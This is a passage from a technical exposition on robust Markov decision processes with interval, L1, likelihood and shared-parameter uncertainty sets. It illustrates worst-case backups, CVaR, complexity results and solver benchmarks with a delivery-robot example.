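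On the robot's short route, the Hoeffding intervals have lower bounds of 0.480 for an on-time arrival and zero for the other two outcomes, which leaves 0.520 of the probability to assign. The worst-case backup first assigns 0.420 to damage, the worst outcome, because that is its upper bound. The remaining 0.100 goes to lateness. On the long route, the lower bounds sum to 0.842. The backup adds 0.084 of the remaining 0.158 to damage and the other 0.074 to lateness, which raises lateness to 0.290.

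| Route | On time (10) | Late (6) | Damaged (0) | Worst-case value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.480 | 0.100 | 0.420 | 5.40 | 9.10 |
| Long | 0.626 | 0.290 | 0.084 | 8.00 | 8.74 |

The nominal planner takes the short route and the robust planner takes the long one. The tighter Clopper–Pearson intervals raise the worst-case values to about 6.2 and 8.4 but lead to the same choice.

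More data can reverse the preference for the long route. Suppose the operators keep testing the short route and the outcome frequencies stay the same. If the short route's intervals have half-width $h$, its worst-case value is $9.10-10h$, because the worst-case distribution moves probability $h$ from the outcome worth 10 to the outcome worth 0. If the long route's intervals do not change, the short route has the higher worst-case value after about 227 trials, when $h$ has fallen to 0.11.

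Sorting from best to worst instead gives the most favourable probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues describe both this optimistic version and the pessimistic one. In the best case, the short route is worth 10 to the robot and the long one 9.10, so the robot would take the short route under the optimistic version. The gap between the best-case and worst-case values, 4.60 for the short route and 1.10 for the long one, shows how uncertain each route's value still is.

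Nature's choice depends only on how the successors rank by value. If the penalty for damage doubled, the worst-case value would fall but the worst-case probabilities would stay the same. There are finitely many rankings, so each state-action pair has finitely many possible worst-case distributions.

### Solving the equation

The planner solves the robust equation like the ordinary one, by starting from a guess and repeating the backup. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a fixed action and fixed probabilities, the resulting scores differ by at most $\gamma d$. Neither minimising over probabilities nor maximising over actions can widen that gap. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and the guesses converge to a single function. Cutting the initial error by a factor of a million takes at most 132 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,375 at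 $\gamma=0.99$.

In the robot example, suppose the robot makes one delivery after another, damage ends its working life, and $\gamma=0.9$. An on-time arrival is then worth $10+0.9V$, a late one $6+0.9V$, and damage $0$. The outcomes keep the same ranking, so the worst-case probabilities do not change. Starting from $V=0$, successive backups give 8.00, 14.59 and 20.03, and the values approach 45.5. The long route is better in every backup.

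For a guarantee, a planner should start from a low estimate, such as the lowest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The estimates then rise towards the robust value and never exceed it. Even if the planner stops early, its current estimate is a lower bound on the robust value of the policy that the last backup selected.

The convergence argument does not use rectangularity. Grand-Clément notes that the Bellman equation has a unique solution for any closed uncertainty set, but this solution may be lower than the true robust value. The two are equal for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. A planner who applies the backup to a set with links between state-action pairs in effect solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set.

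With an interval set, the planner never needs to randomise. Nature can respond to each action separately, so the worst-case value of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their separate worst-case values, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The planner may need to randomise when the set links the actions. In an example from Suilen, Badings and colleagues, two actions depend in opposite ways on one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent can guarantee only 55 if nature sees the action before setting that probability, but gets 75 if nature must commit first, because nature's best choice is then 0.5.

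For interval sets, it also makes no difference whether nature or the planner moves first. Grand-Clément proves that some transition function in the set is worst for the robust policy, and that the robust policy is optimal for that function. The robust planner therefore acts like an ordinary planner using a single pessimistic model, which for the robot is the model in the table above. The planner cannot specify this model in advance, because it depends on which states are bad, and that depends on the solution.

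### What kind of risk aversion this is

The sorting procedure splits an action's probability into the lower bounds $\ell(s')$, which nature cannot move, and the spare probability $B$, which nature can distribute among the next states up to their upper bounds. Let $w(s')=u(s')-\ell(s')$ be the width of each interval and $W$ the sum of the widths. Nature's choice is then $p=\ell+q$, where $0\le q(s')\le w(s')$ and the $q(s')$ add up to $B$.

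Dividing $q$ by $B$ gives a probability distribution $p'=q/B$, which has to satisfy

$$0\le p'(s')\le \frac{w(s')}{B}=\frac{1}{B/W}\cdot\frac{w(s')}{W}$$

This constraint also appears in the theory of risk measures. Grand-Clément gives a formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level λ, the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes: it is the lowest expected value over all distributions that assign no outcome more than $1/\lambda$ times its original probability. In the constraint above, the original distribution is $w/W$ and the level is $B/W$. It follows that

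$$\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,x(s')=\sum_{s'}\ell(s')\,x(s')+B\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_{B/W}(x)$$

where the CVaR is taken under the distribution $w/W$. The backup is thus an ordinary average over the probability that the data have settled, plus a tail average over the probability that they have not.

| Route | Settled part | Spare probability $B$ | CVaR level $B/W$ | CVaR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
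| Short | 4.80 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 1.15 | 5.40 |
| Long | 7.56 | 0.158 | 0.42 | 2.81 | 8.00 |

The two routes have similar CVaR levels. The short route does much worse mainly because more than half of its probability is exposed to the tail average, compared with 16% on the long route. As data accumulate, $B$ goes to zero and the backup becomes the ordinary expected value. If every interval is [0, 1], $B$ is 1 and the backup returns the value of the worst successor.

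The tail average uses the distribution $w/W$, which depends on the widths of the intervals, instead of the nominal probabilities. On the short route, damage has an observed frequency of 5% but a weight of 30%, because its interval is nearly as wide as the others. On the long route, its frequency is 1% and its weight is 22%. An outcome that appears rare in the data still matters to a robust planner because the data cannot rule it out. The intervals also determine the level of the CVaR, so the planner does not choose it.

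The formula is simpler when all the intervals have the same half-width $h$ and none has been clipped at 0 or 1. The level is then exactly one half, and the distribution $w/W$ gives every successor the same weight. The worst-case value is the nominal value minus a penalty:

$$h\times\Bigl(\text{sum of }x\text{ over the best half of successors}-\text{sum of }x\text{ over the worst half}\Bigr)$$

If the number of successors is odd, the formula omits the middle one. The robot's intervals are clipped, but the formula still holds because the clipped intervals contain the worst-case probabilities. The penalty is $10h$ on both routes, which is 3.70 for the short one and 0.74 for the long one.

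This penalty is the product of the planner's uncertainty about the probabilities and the difference in value between outcomes. It is zero if the planner knows the probabilities exactly, because $h$ is then zero, or if all outcomes are equally good. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) describes such a planner as neutral towards chance but averse to errors in the model.

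With limited data, the same planner can still look averse to chance. Suppose that, over 20 trials each, one action has given a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and another has given 6 half the time and 4 otherwise. Both have a nominal value of 5. With the half-width of 0.37 from the robot example, their worst-case values are 1.30 and 4.26, so the planner prefers the steadier action. After 2,000 trials of each, the worst-case values are 4.63 and 4.93, and in the limit both are 5. An observer who saw only the early choices could not distinguish this planner from one that dislikes variability itself and would prefer the steadier action after any amount of data.

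### A lower bound for every policy at once

Interval sets carry a confidence level, and the backup turns it into a guarantee about returns. If the set contains the true transition function $P^\ast$, a policy's true value is at least its robust value, because $P^\ast$ is one of the functions that nature could have chosen. That condition does not mention a policy, so whenever it holds, the inequality holds for all policies together. With $\underline V^{\pi}(s)$ for the robust value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, this means that

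$$\Pr\Bigl(V^{\pi}_{P^\ast}(s)\ge\underline V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{ for all }\pi\text{ and }s\Bigr)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The planner can therefore use the data to compare any number of policies and pick the one with the highest robust value, and the bound still applies to that policy. The nominal model gives no such guarantee. Mannor and colleagues showed that an estimate that is unbiased for each action separately is biased upward for the action the planner selects. Separate confidence intervals for each policy's value could correct for this selection, but they would need a union bound over every policy, whereas an interval set needs to cover only the transition probabilities. The catalogue firm's model, with 64 states and two actions, has $2^{64}$ deterministic policies, or about 18 quintillion.

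With at least 95% confidence, the robot's expected return is at least 5.40 on the short route and at least 8.00 on the long route. The short route's nominal value of 9.10 has no guarantee. Any single run can still end in damage, because the bounds apply only to the expected return.

The same inequality limits how much the planner can lose by being cautious. Let $\pi^\ast$ be the policy that is truly best, and $\pi_R$ the one with the highest robust value. If the set contains $P^\ast$, then

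$$V^{\pi_R}_{P^\ast}(s)\;\ge\;\underline V^{\pi_R}(s)\;\ge\;\underline V^{\pi^\ast}(s)$$

so the robust policy falls short of the best one by no more than the difference between the true value of $\pi^\ast$ and its robust value. If the nominal model happened to be exactly right, this limit would be 3.70 for the robot, and the actual loss from taking the long route would be 0.36. The limit depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Poor data about other actions cannot make it worse.

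### Why fixed and time-varying nature give the same value

In discounted problems with no time limit and a rectangular set, nature gains nothing from being able to choose again every time the agent returns to a state. The backup seems to allow this, although the statistical argument assumes one fixed transition function. Once the planner's policy is fixed, nature faces its own Markov decision process, in which it observes the state and picks a distribution from the intervals to minimise the discounted total. Rectangularity lets it choose freely in each state. An ordinary discounted process always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it returns to a state. Nature therefore has an optimal response that never changes, which is a single transition function in $\mathcal U$.

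In the robot's repeated deliveries, damage is always the worst outcome and an on-time arrival always the best, so nature gains nothing by changing the probabilities from one day to the next. Suilen, Badings and colleagues trace the general result to Iyengar's work. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* that nature would also gain nothing from remembering the past.

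The equivalence can fail when the horizon is finite, because the ranking of successors may then depend on the number of steps left. Suppose one successor gives a single immediate reward of 5, and another gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The first is worse for the agent with ten steps left, but the second is worse with three. If the agent can take the same action in the same state at both times, a nature that can change the transition probabilities between those times will do more harm than one that must keep them fixed.

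The equivalence also makes the guarantee stronger than the statistical argument alone suggests. The robust value is still a lower bound if the true probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay inside the intervals. However, intervals estimated from past data do not ensure that future probabilities will stay inside them.

### How caution compounds over many steps

A small pessimistic adjustment to each step can have a large effect on a long plan. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each fails with probability 0.01. The chance of completing it is $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. After 5 failures in 500 trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is roughly 0.03 per step, which gives a worst-case chance of success of $0.97^{20}$, or 0.54. With Hoeffding's upper bound of 0.084, the worst-case chance is 0.17.

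Whether 0.54 is a sensible figure depends on whether the steps share the same unknown failure probability. If the robot repeats the same action in the same state 20 times, they do, and 0.54 is correct if that probability really is 0.03. But if the task consists of 20 different actions, each with its own 500 trials, the worst case requires all 20 estimates to be far too low at the same time, which is much less likely than a single such error. Pooling the 10,000 trials, with 100 failures, would put the average failure probability below about 0.013 at the same confidence level, and so the chance of success at about 0.77 or more. A rectangular set cannot include this limit on the average, because it allows each probability to take its worst value independently of the others.

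The same effect occurs in discounted problems. When the robot makes repeated deliveries by the long route until it is damaged, the nominal value is 80.2 and the robust value is 45.5. The worst case reduces the value by 43%, compared with 8% for a single delivery, mainly because its higher damage probability shortens the robot's expected working life. If the worst case causes a loss of $c$ at every step, the total loss is $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $100c$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

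### Computing time and software

For a state-action pair with $n$ successors, sorting takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations and assigning probabilities takes on the order of $n$. A general linear-programming method would need about $n^{3.5}$ operations, times a factor that depends on the number of digits in the input. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the ranking is the same for every state-action pair, so the planner needs to sort the states only once per round.

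Repeating the backup approaches the robust value but may never reach it exactly, whereas policy iteration does. The planner starts with any policy, finds the worst transition function for it, computes the policy's robust value, and then switches each state to the action with the best worst-case backup. It stops when no state changes. Finding the worst transition function takes a similar inner loop, which evaluates the current transition function, re-sorts the successors to choose a new one, and repeats.

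The open question was how many rounds this takes in the worst case. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if a polynomial in the size of the problem, here the numbers of states and actions, limits its arithmetic steps regardless of how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Ye proved in 2011 that ordinary Markov decision processes with a fixed discount factor have such an algorithm. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, extended this to robust planning with one radius per state-action pair, the form that Hoeffding's inequality produces. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they show that the number of outer rounds is at most of the order of

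$$|S|\,|A|\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

The fraction is about 22 at $\gamma=0.9$, 458 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999, so the result is useful only if the discount factor is not close to 1.

The inner loop was the hard part of the proof, because nature chooses from infinitely many distributions. The proof tracks the largest remaining discrepancy, which is the probability nature should still move from one successor to another, weighted by the difference in their values. This discrepancy must halve within a certain number of rounds, about 116 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, because otherwise the error in the value would be larger than the convergence rate allows. The sorting procedure also limits the sizes the discrepancy can take, because it sets all but one of nature's probabilities to the nominal value plus or minus the radius, or to 0 or 1. The discrepancy is therefore a sum or difference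 of numbers from a limited set. Such sums have only about $|S|\log|S|$ possible orders of magnitude, counted in powers of two, so the discrepancy can halve only about that many times before it reaches zero. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's AI system for mathematical research, later found a stronger version of the theorem behind this counting step, which the authors published alongside their own.

Behzadian, Petrik and Ho, who published the fast sorting method for these sets in 2021, had stated that a polynomial bound followed from a 2013 result about turn-based two-player games. Asadi and colleagues show in the same article that it does not follow. The only known translation into such a game gives nature one action for every corner of each uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. With 20 successors and no clipping, there are 184,756 corners. The 2021 claim also concerned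 s-rectangular sets, to which that translation does not apply.

Clopper–Pearson intervals have unequal widths, so this proof does not cover them. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, shows that policy iteration takes polynomial time for all interval sets, and for any other rectangular set described by linear inequalities, again at a fixed discount factor. The bound is not strongly polynomial because each round solves linear programs, for which no strongly polynomial method was known when Pérez wrote. Such a method for that step would make the whole algorithm strongly polynomial. If the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1, a polynomial method would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs whose complexity is a long-standing question. This holds even if every interval is [0,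 1].

In practice, policy iteration needs far fewer rounds than these bounds allow. In their follow-up, Asadi and colleagues lowered the bound on the inner loop by a factor of $|S|$ and ran the algorithm in exact arithmetic on problems with up to 256 states. On four standard problems (grid navigation, inventory management, machine replacement and randomly generated processes), the number of rounds grew very slowly and stayed in the low double digits. It grew linearly with the number of states only on a chain of states they had designed to be difficult. All the counts were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

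Planners need not write the backup themselves, since PRISM, Storm and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl all support robust planning. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, compared their package with PRISM and an older program, bmdp-tool, on 35 models with up to tens of millions of transitions. The task was to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. On the largest model, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds, PRISM took 1,235, and the new package took 372 on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card. The graphics card helps because the backups for different states are independent and distributing the spare probability can also run in parallel. Once the program has a running total of the interval widths in sorted order, it can compute every successor's share at once.

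## The case for sets that bound whole distributions or shared parameters

The interval backup is fast because each probability has its own bounds, and the only constraint linking the probabilities is that they sum to 1. Critics of interval sets object to this freedom. Each bound may be reasonable on its own, but the worst case puts nearly every probability at its limit at once, and that combination can be extremely unlikely given the data.

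Suppose an action has ten possible successors, each of which occurred in 50 of 500 trials, and the planner allows an error probability of 0.025 for this state-action pair. Hoeffding's inequality gives every successor the interval 0.10 ± 0.082. Nature can then raise the five worst successors to 0.182 each and lower the five best to 0.018 each, which moves 0.41 of the total probability. The five worst successors would then have a combined probability of 0.91, and the chance of seeing them in half or fewer of the 500 trials, as happened here, would be less than 1 in $10^{100}$.

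Nilim and El Ghaoui objected to interval matrices on statistical grounds, and to polytopes, which are sets described by arbitrary linear inequalities, because they require a lot of computation. The computational objection does not apply to intervals, because sorting solves their inner problem quickly.

### Likelihood sets

Nilim and El Ghaoui's alternative limits how badly a candidate distribution $p$ may fit the observed frequencies $f$ as a whole. They measure the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

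$$D(f\|p)=\sum_j f(j)\,\ln\frac{f(j)}{p(j)}$$

This is zero if $p=f$ and positive otherwise. After $N$ trials, the data are $e^{-N D(f\|p)}$ times as probable under $p$ as under $f$, the distribution that fits them best. The set of all $p$ with $D(f\|p)\le\kappa$ therefore contains every distribution under which the data are at least $e^{-N\kappa}$ times as probable as under the best fit. A large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others.

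Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest choosing κ either by resampling the data or by using a large-sample approximation. In the approximation, $2N\kappa$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of successors. For the example with ten successors, the quantile is 19.0 and κ is 0.019. The resulting confidence level is approximate and least reliable for outcomes with few or no observations.

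The inner problem is to find the distribution in this set with the lowest average of $x$, the value of moving to each successor. The solution has the form

$$p(j)=\frac{c\,f(j)}{x(j)+\mu}$$

so nature multiplies each frequency by a factor that is larger for worse successors. The constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, which leaves one unknown, μ. A smaller μ tilts the distribution further towards bad outcomes. The planner finds the right value by bisection, halving the range of candidates until the divergence equals κ. (If the worst successor has never occurred, nature may also give it some probability directly.) The work grows in proportion to the number of successors, times the logarithm of the required precision.

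If the ten successors have values 1, 2, ..., 10, their nominal average is 5.5. The worst distribution in the likelihood set raises the probability of the worst successor from 0.10 to 0.137 and lowers that of the best to 0.074, which gives an average of 4.94. With the Hoeffding intervals, the worst average is 3.46.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets with the arguments reversed, $D(p\|q)\le\kappa$, where $q$ is a reference distribution. This divergence is infinite whenever $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $q$. If the planner used the observed frequencies as $q$, the set would exclude every distribution that gives positive probability to a successor state not yet observed. Their definition therefore requires $q$ to be positive for every successor state.

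### The L1 ball

A simpler way to bound the whole distribution is to limit the sum of the absolute errors:

$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\Bigl\{\,p:\ \sum_{s'}\bigl|p(s')-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\le\varepsilon,\ \ p(s')\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Bigr\}$$

The usual radius comes from an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For $m$ possible successors and $N$ trials,

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_{s'}|\hat p(s')-p(s')|\ge\varepsilon\Bigr)\;\le\;(2^m-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

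The bound follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to groups of successors instead of single ones. The sum of absolute errors is twice the largest error in the total probability of any group. The union bound covers all $2^m-2$ groups other than the empty one and the full set. Setting the right-hand side equal to the error probability for the pair gives the radius.

The backup is even simpler than for intervals. Nature adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the probability of the worst successor and takes the same amount from the best one, then from the next best if the best runs out. The amount is half the radius because each unit of probability moved counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

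For the robot's two routes, the L1 ball and the unclipped Hoeffding intervals are the same set. Three outcomes give six groups, the three single outcomes and their three complements, which correspond to the upper and lower limits of the three intervals. Half the L1 radius equals the Hoeffding half-width, 0.370 on the short route and 0.074 on the long one, so the worst-case values are again 5.40 and 8.00.

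Ten successors form 1,022 groups, but covering them all widens the bound only modestly because their number enters only through a logarithm. Half the radius is 0.103, compared with a Hoeffding half-width of 0.082. A single probability can therefore move slightly further than the intervals would allow, but the total probability that nature can move falls from 0.41 to 0.10.

Asadi and colleagues prove that policy iteration finds an exact solution in strongly polynomial time for L1 balls when the discount factor is fixed, as it does for sets with one interval radius per state-action pair. For the balls between these two, including the Euclidean ball, they show that exact planning is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of roots exceeds a given number. For square roots, that problem has been open since 1976. Approximate planning avoids this difficulty.

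### Which shape gives the tighter bound

The comparison depends on how the planner computes the intervals and on which bad outcomes are possible. The table uses 500 trials, ten successors and an error probability of 0.025 for the state-action pair. In the middle columns, each successor occurred 50 times, and the successors' values run from 1 to 10. In the last column, nine successors occurred about equally often and the tenth, a disaster, never occurred.

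| Set | Most probability nature can move | Worst-case average (nominal 5.5) | Highest probability of the unseen disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.41 | 3.46 | 0.082 |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 0.19 | 4.49 | 0.013 |
| L1 ball | 0.10 | 4.58 | 0.103 |
| Likelihood set (approximate) | 0.10 | 4.94 | 0.019 |

Most of the L1 ball's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with Hoeffding intervals. Clopper–Pearson intervals let nature move almost twice as much probability as the L1 ball does, but they limit how much each successor can gain or lose. Nature therefore has to spread the change over all the successors, which lowers the expected value by only about 5 per unit of probability moved. The L1 ball lowers it by about 9 per unit, because nearly all the probability that moves goes from the best successor to the worst. As a result, the two sets give nearly equal worst-case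 averages.

The L1 ball handles the unseen disaster worst of the four sets. It limits only the total change in the row's probabilities, so nature can use the whole limit to make one outcome more likely, however strong the evidence that this outcome is rare. If each ordinary outcome has a value of 10 and the disaster has a value of −1,000, the worst-case average is about −94 with the L1 ball and −3 with Clopper–Pearson intervals. A planner concerned mainly with rare catastrophes has good reason to prefer the intervals.

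The L1 ball also works badly when there are many possible successors. With 1,000 successors and the same 500 trials, it would let nature send 0.83 of the probability to the worst state, even if the agent had never reached it. Clopper–Pearson intervals would limit the probability of that unreached state to 0.022, although nature could raise the probabilities of other unseen states at the same time.

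A planner can combine the interval and L1 sets by intersecting them and allotting half the error probability to each. In the ten-successor example, nature could then move at most 0.106 of the probability in total and give the unseen disaster at most 0.015. The only change to the sorting procedure is that nature stops once the total probability it has moved reaches half the L1 radius. The likelihood set does well in both columns on its own, but its confidence level is less certain.

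### Errors that are linked across states

Each of these shapes constrains the transition probabilities of one state-action pair. The same objection applies to the whole model, because a rectangular set allows every row of the transition function to be at its worst at the same time.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's construction shows how much larger the uncertainty set becomes when each row is bounded separately. It starts from a likelihood region for all the rows together, which limits the sum of their divergences. Take a model with 100 rows of ten successors, an equal number of trials for each row, and a confidence level of 95%. The large-sample limit on the sum of $2N D$ over the rows is about 971. If the planner instead builds a separate set for each row and divides the error probability among them, each row may reach 29.7, or 2,970 in all. The product of these sets therefore admits models whose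 total divergence is about three times what the joint region allows. Projecting the joint region onto single rows, as Nilim and El Ghaoui do to make it tractable, gives an even larger set, because each row may then use the entire 971.

Transition probabilities in different states can also depend on a common cause. For example, a wet floor makes every corridor more slippery, and a weak radio channel fails at every location that relies on it. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) argue that many applications have such common factors, and that letting nature perturb each state's transition probabilities independently can be very conservative.

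The obvious remedy is to include the links between rows in the uncertainty set, but this generally makes planning intractable, even when the links are simple. In the NP-hardness proof that Grand-Clément presents, the only link is that the probabilities into each state must sum to 1, as well as those out of it. The agent earns a reward only in its starting state, so the worst-case transitions take it on a tour through every other state, if the network has one.

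### Partial remedies

An s-rectangular set can link the actions within a state, so it can represent the earlier example, in which one of two actions must lead to the good state. If $p$ may take any value from 0 to 1, the robust value stays at 2.37 instead of falling to zero. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that policy iteration solves such problems efficiently, but the set still cannot account for the link between states that share a cause.

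Factor models do link different states. Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that every row is a mixture of a few unknown distributions, or factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i$$

The planner knows the weights $u_{s,a}(i)$, and nature chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. A change to one factor affects every row that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that the planner can still compute an optimal policy efficiently and that this policy can be deterministic. In their two numerical examples, it had a better nominal return and did better in simulations than the policy from an s-rectangular set.

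Grand-Clément's later analysis makes the links look less important. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return under the factor model as under the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because every row is evaluated with the same value function, so the $w_i$ that is worst for one row is worst for all of them, and choosing it separately for each row would not lower the return further. Any advantage the factor model has over another rectangular set must therefore come from the size or shape of the factor sets rather than from the links. That advantage can be large when there are only a few factors to estimate.

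If rewards do depend on the next state, the problem becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. The expected reward is then quadratic in the unknown distribution, which enters once for the current state and once for the next. A method that could minimise this quadratic expression could also find the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network, which is a known NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding this proof.

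Another remedy, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets nature deviate from the nominal model at most $k$ times in one run. The planner adds the number of deviations so far to the state, which creates $k+1$ copies of the original problem, and solves the enlarged problem by the usual backup. In the earlier task of 20 steps, each with a nominal failure probability of 0.01 and a worst-case one of 0.03, limiting nature to three deviations raises the worst-case chance of success from 0.54 to 0.77.

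This suits temporary disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a brief equipment fault. It models estimation error poorly, because a wrongly estimated probability is wrong on every visit. Grand-Clément also points out that the planner must know how many deviations have already occurred, although an agent normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it.

### Narrowing intervals through shared parameters

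*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Yannik Schnitzer, Alessandro Abate and David Parker, uses parameters shared between transitions to shrink the intervals themselves. The planner must know a formula for each transition probability but not the values of the parameters in it. In their main example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$. The coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the position, while the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown but the same at every position.

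The method first pools the counts of all transitions that share a formula and computes one confidence interval for each distinct formula. It then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy every interval. Suppose one transition has probability θ and another has probability 1 − θ, and both intervals are [0.4, 0.7]. The second interval implies that θ is at most 0.6, so θ must lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Separate intervals would allow both transitions to have probability 0.7, which is impossible. The extra step adds no error probability, because the true parameters satisfy every interval whenever all the intervals are correct.

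The resulting set links different states, so exact planning is again hard. The researchers propose three larger sets that keep the guarantee:

- Nature may choose different parameter values for each state-action pair, as long as each choice satisfies all the intervals. This is the tightest of the three, but every backup requires a linear program for each pair.
- The planner finds the lowest and highest value that each formula can take and uses these as new intervals. This takes two linear programs per formula, all before planning starts. The new intervals are never wider than the old ones.
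- The planner finds the range of each parameter and computes the intervals from those ranges. This takes only two linear programs per parameter, but it discards the links between parameters, so some intervals can be wider than the originals.

If a formula multiplies parameters together, the constraints are no longer linear, so the method replaces each product with a new variable and four linear inequalities that enclose its possible values. This enlarges the set slightly but preserves the guarantee.

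The researchers tested the method on six kinds of problem with known formulas, at three sizes each. They simulated 100,000 runs with random actions, built each set at a 99.9% confidence level, and computed lower and upper bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy. The table compares the original intervals, which already pooled identical formulas, with the second option. It shows the largest version of each problem, except for the middle version of the parallel betting games.

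| Problem | States | Quantity | Original intervals | Narrowed intervals | Seconds, original / narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 294,458 | Chance of safe arrival | 0.628–0.920 | 0.754–0.850 | 688 / 883 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | Expected money | 17.5–263 | 56.5–65.5 | 25 / 53 |
| Customer engagement | 19,994 | Expected cost | 39.1–45.4 | 41.3–43.8 | 70 / 66 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | Chance of success | 0–0.877 | 0.599–0.635 | 2,169 / 2,306 |
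| Underwater glider | 4,757 | Expected time | 66.4–35,254 | 75.6–76.0 | 53 / 49 |
| Parallel betting games | 21,006 | Expected money | 26.4–40.6 | 31.1–32.9 | 2.9 / 6.4 |

The original intervals guarantee nothing for the rover and almost nothing for the glider. The narrowed intervals bound both values tightly, with similar planning time in most cases. The gain is large because observations at one location now also provide information about others, including some the agent has never visited.

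The tighter first option improved little on the narrowed intervals. In the aircraft problem, it tightened the range from 0.754–0.850 to 0.769–0.838 but took 4,464 seconds instead of 883. It matched the narrowed intervals in the betting and engagement problems and did not finish within two hours on any of the rover models. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from sharing data, since the narrowed intervals still let each probability vary separately. The experiments do not measure how much more the fully linked set would help, because none of the methods solves it.

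The third option was erratic. On the smallest engagement problem, it widened the range of the expected cost from 38.4–49.3 to 16.6–5,422, probably because the parameters there are weights that must sum to 1 and separate ranges do not enforce this. But it was the only one of the three to finish on the largest pair of parallel betting games, which has 185,209 distinct formulas. It narrowed the range there from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7, but took 666 seconds instead of 21.

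The researchers also tried an ellipsoid, a rounded set of parameter values built with a method from regression theory. It gave looser bounds on most problems, though not on the largest aircraft model. Runs that used the ellipsoid directly in the backup, without first converting it to intervals, timed out on every problem.

In another test on smaller models, the planner chose which experiments to run and updated the set as it learned. To reach a given guaranteed value, it needed up to ten times fewer runs with the tightest set than with the original intervals.

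### What defenders of plain intervals can reply

Shared parameters help only if the formulas are right. In all these tests, the researchers generated the data from the same formulas they gave the planner, so the results show how much correct formulas help but not how well the method tolerates errors in them. An engineer may know how signal strength varies with position, but few people could write a formula for how patients respond to a treatment.

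The method can sometimes detect wrong formulas. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, either the formulas are wrong or a rare error has occurred. With correct formulas, the probability that no values satisfy all the intervals is at most δ. The researchers advise returning to the intervals in that case. The planner should then use intervals from unpooled counts, because pooling relies on the same formulas. But wrong formulas may still leave some parameter values that satisfy all the intervals, and the planner would then have no warning that its narrow set excludes the truth.

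Plain intervals need no such knowledge. Each bound depends only on the counts for its own transition, so an engineer can check it by hand, and new data for one action do not require recomputing the bounds for the rest of the model. Clopper–Pearson intervals are also nearly as tight as an L1 ball in the ten-successor example and far better at limiting the probability of a disaster that has never occurred.

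Defenders of interval sets can also point out that the most practical version of the shared-parameter method produces one. The planner uses the formulas once to tighten the bounds, then runs the ordinary sorting backup. When reliable formulas are available, the results are a strong argument against computing each interval from its own counts alone, but not against planning with intervals.

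## The case for optimising a percentile instead of covering the true model

The sets described so far differ in shape, but planners size all of them to contain the true transition function with probability $1-\delta$. A planner needs a return that the chosen policy will reach with that probability. Containing the true model is sufficient for a set to provide such a return, but not necessary.

Suppose the set for the robot's short route had a single member, with probabilities of 0.70 for punctuality, 0.08 for lateness and 0.22 for damage. The true probabilities are almost certainly different. But this member has an expected value of 7.48, and if the route's true expected value is at least 7.48 with probability 95%, the one-member set gives a valid 95% bound. Covering the true model protects every policy under every choice of rewards, but the operators will carry out only one policy, with one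 choice of rewards. The case for optimising a percentile is that they shouldn't have to accept a lower bound to protect policies and rewards they won't use.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applied the guarantee directly to the return. In the Bayesian version of their criterion, the planner starts from a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. If $\tilde P$ is a model drawn from the resulting posterior distribution, the planner solves

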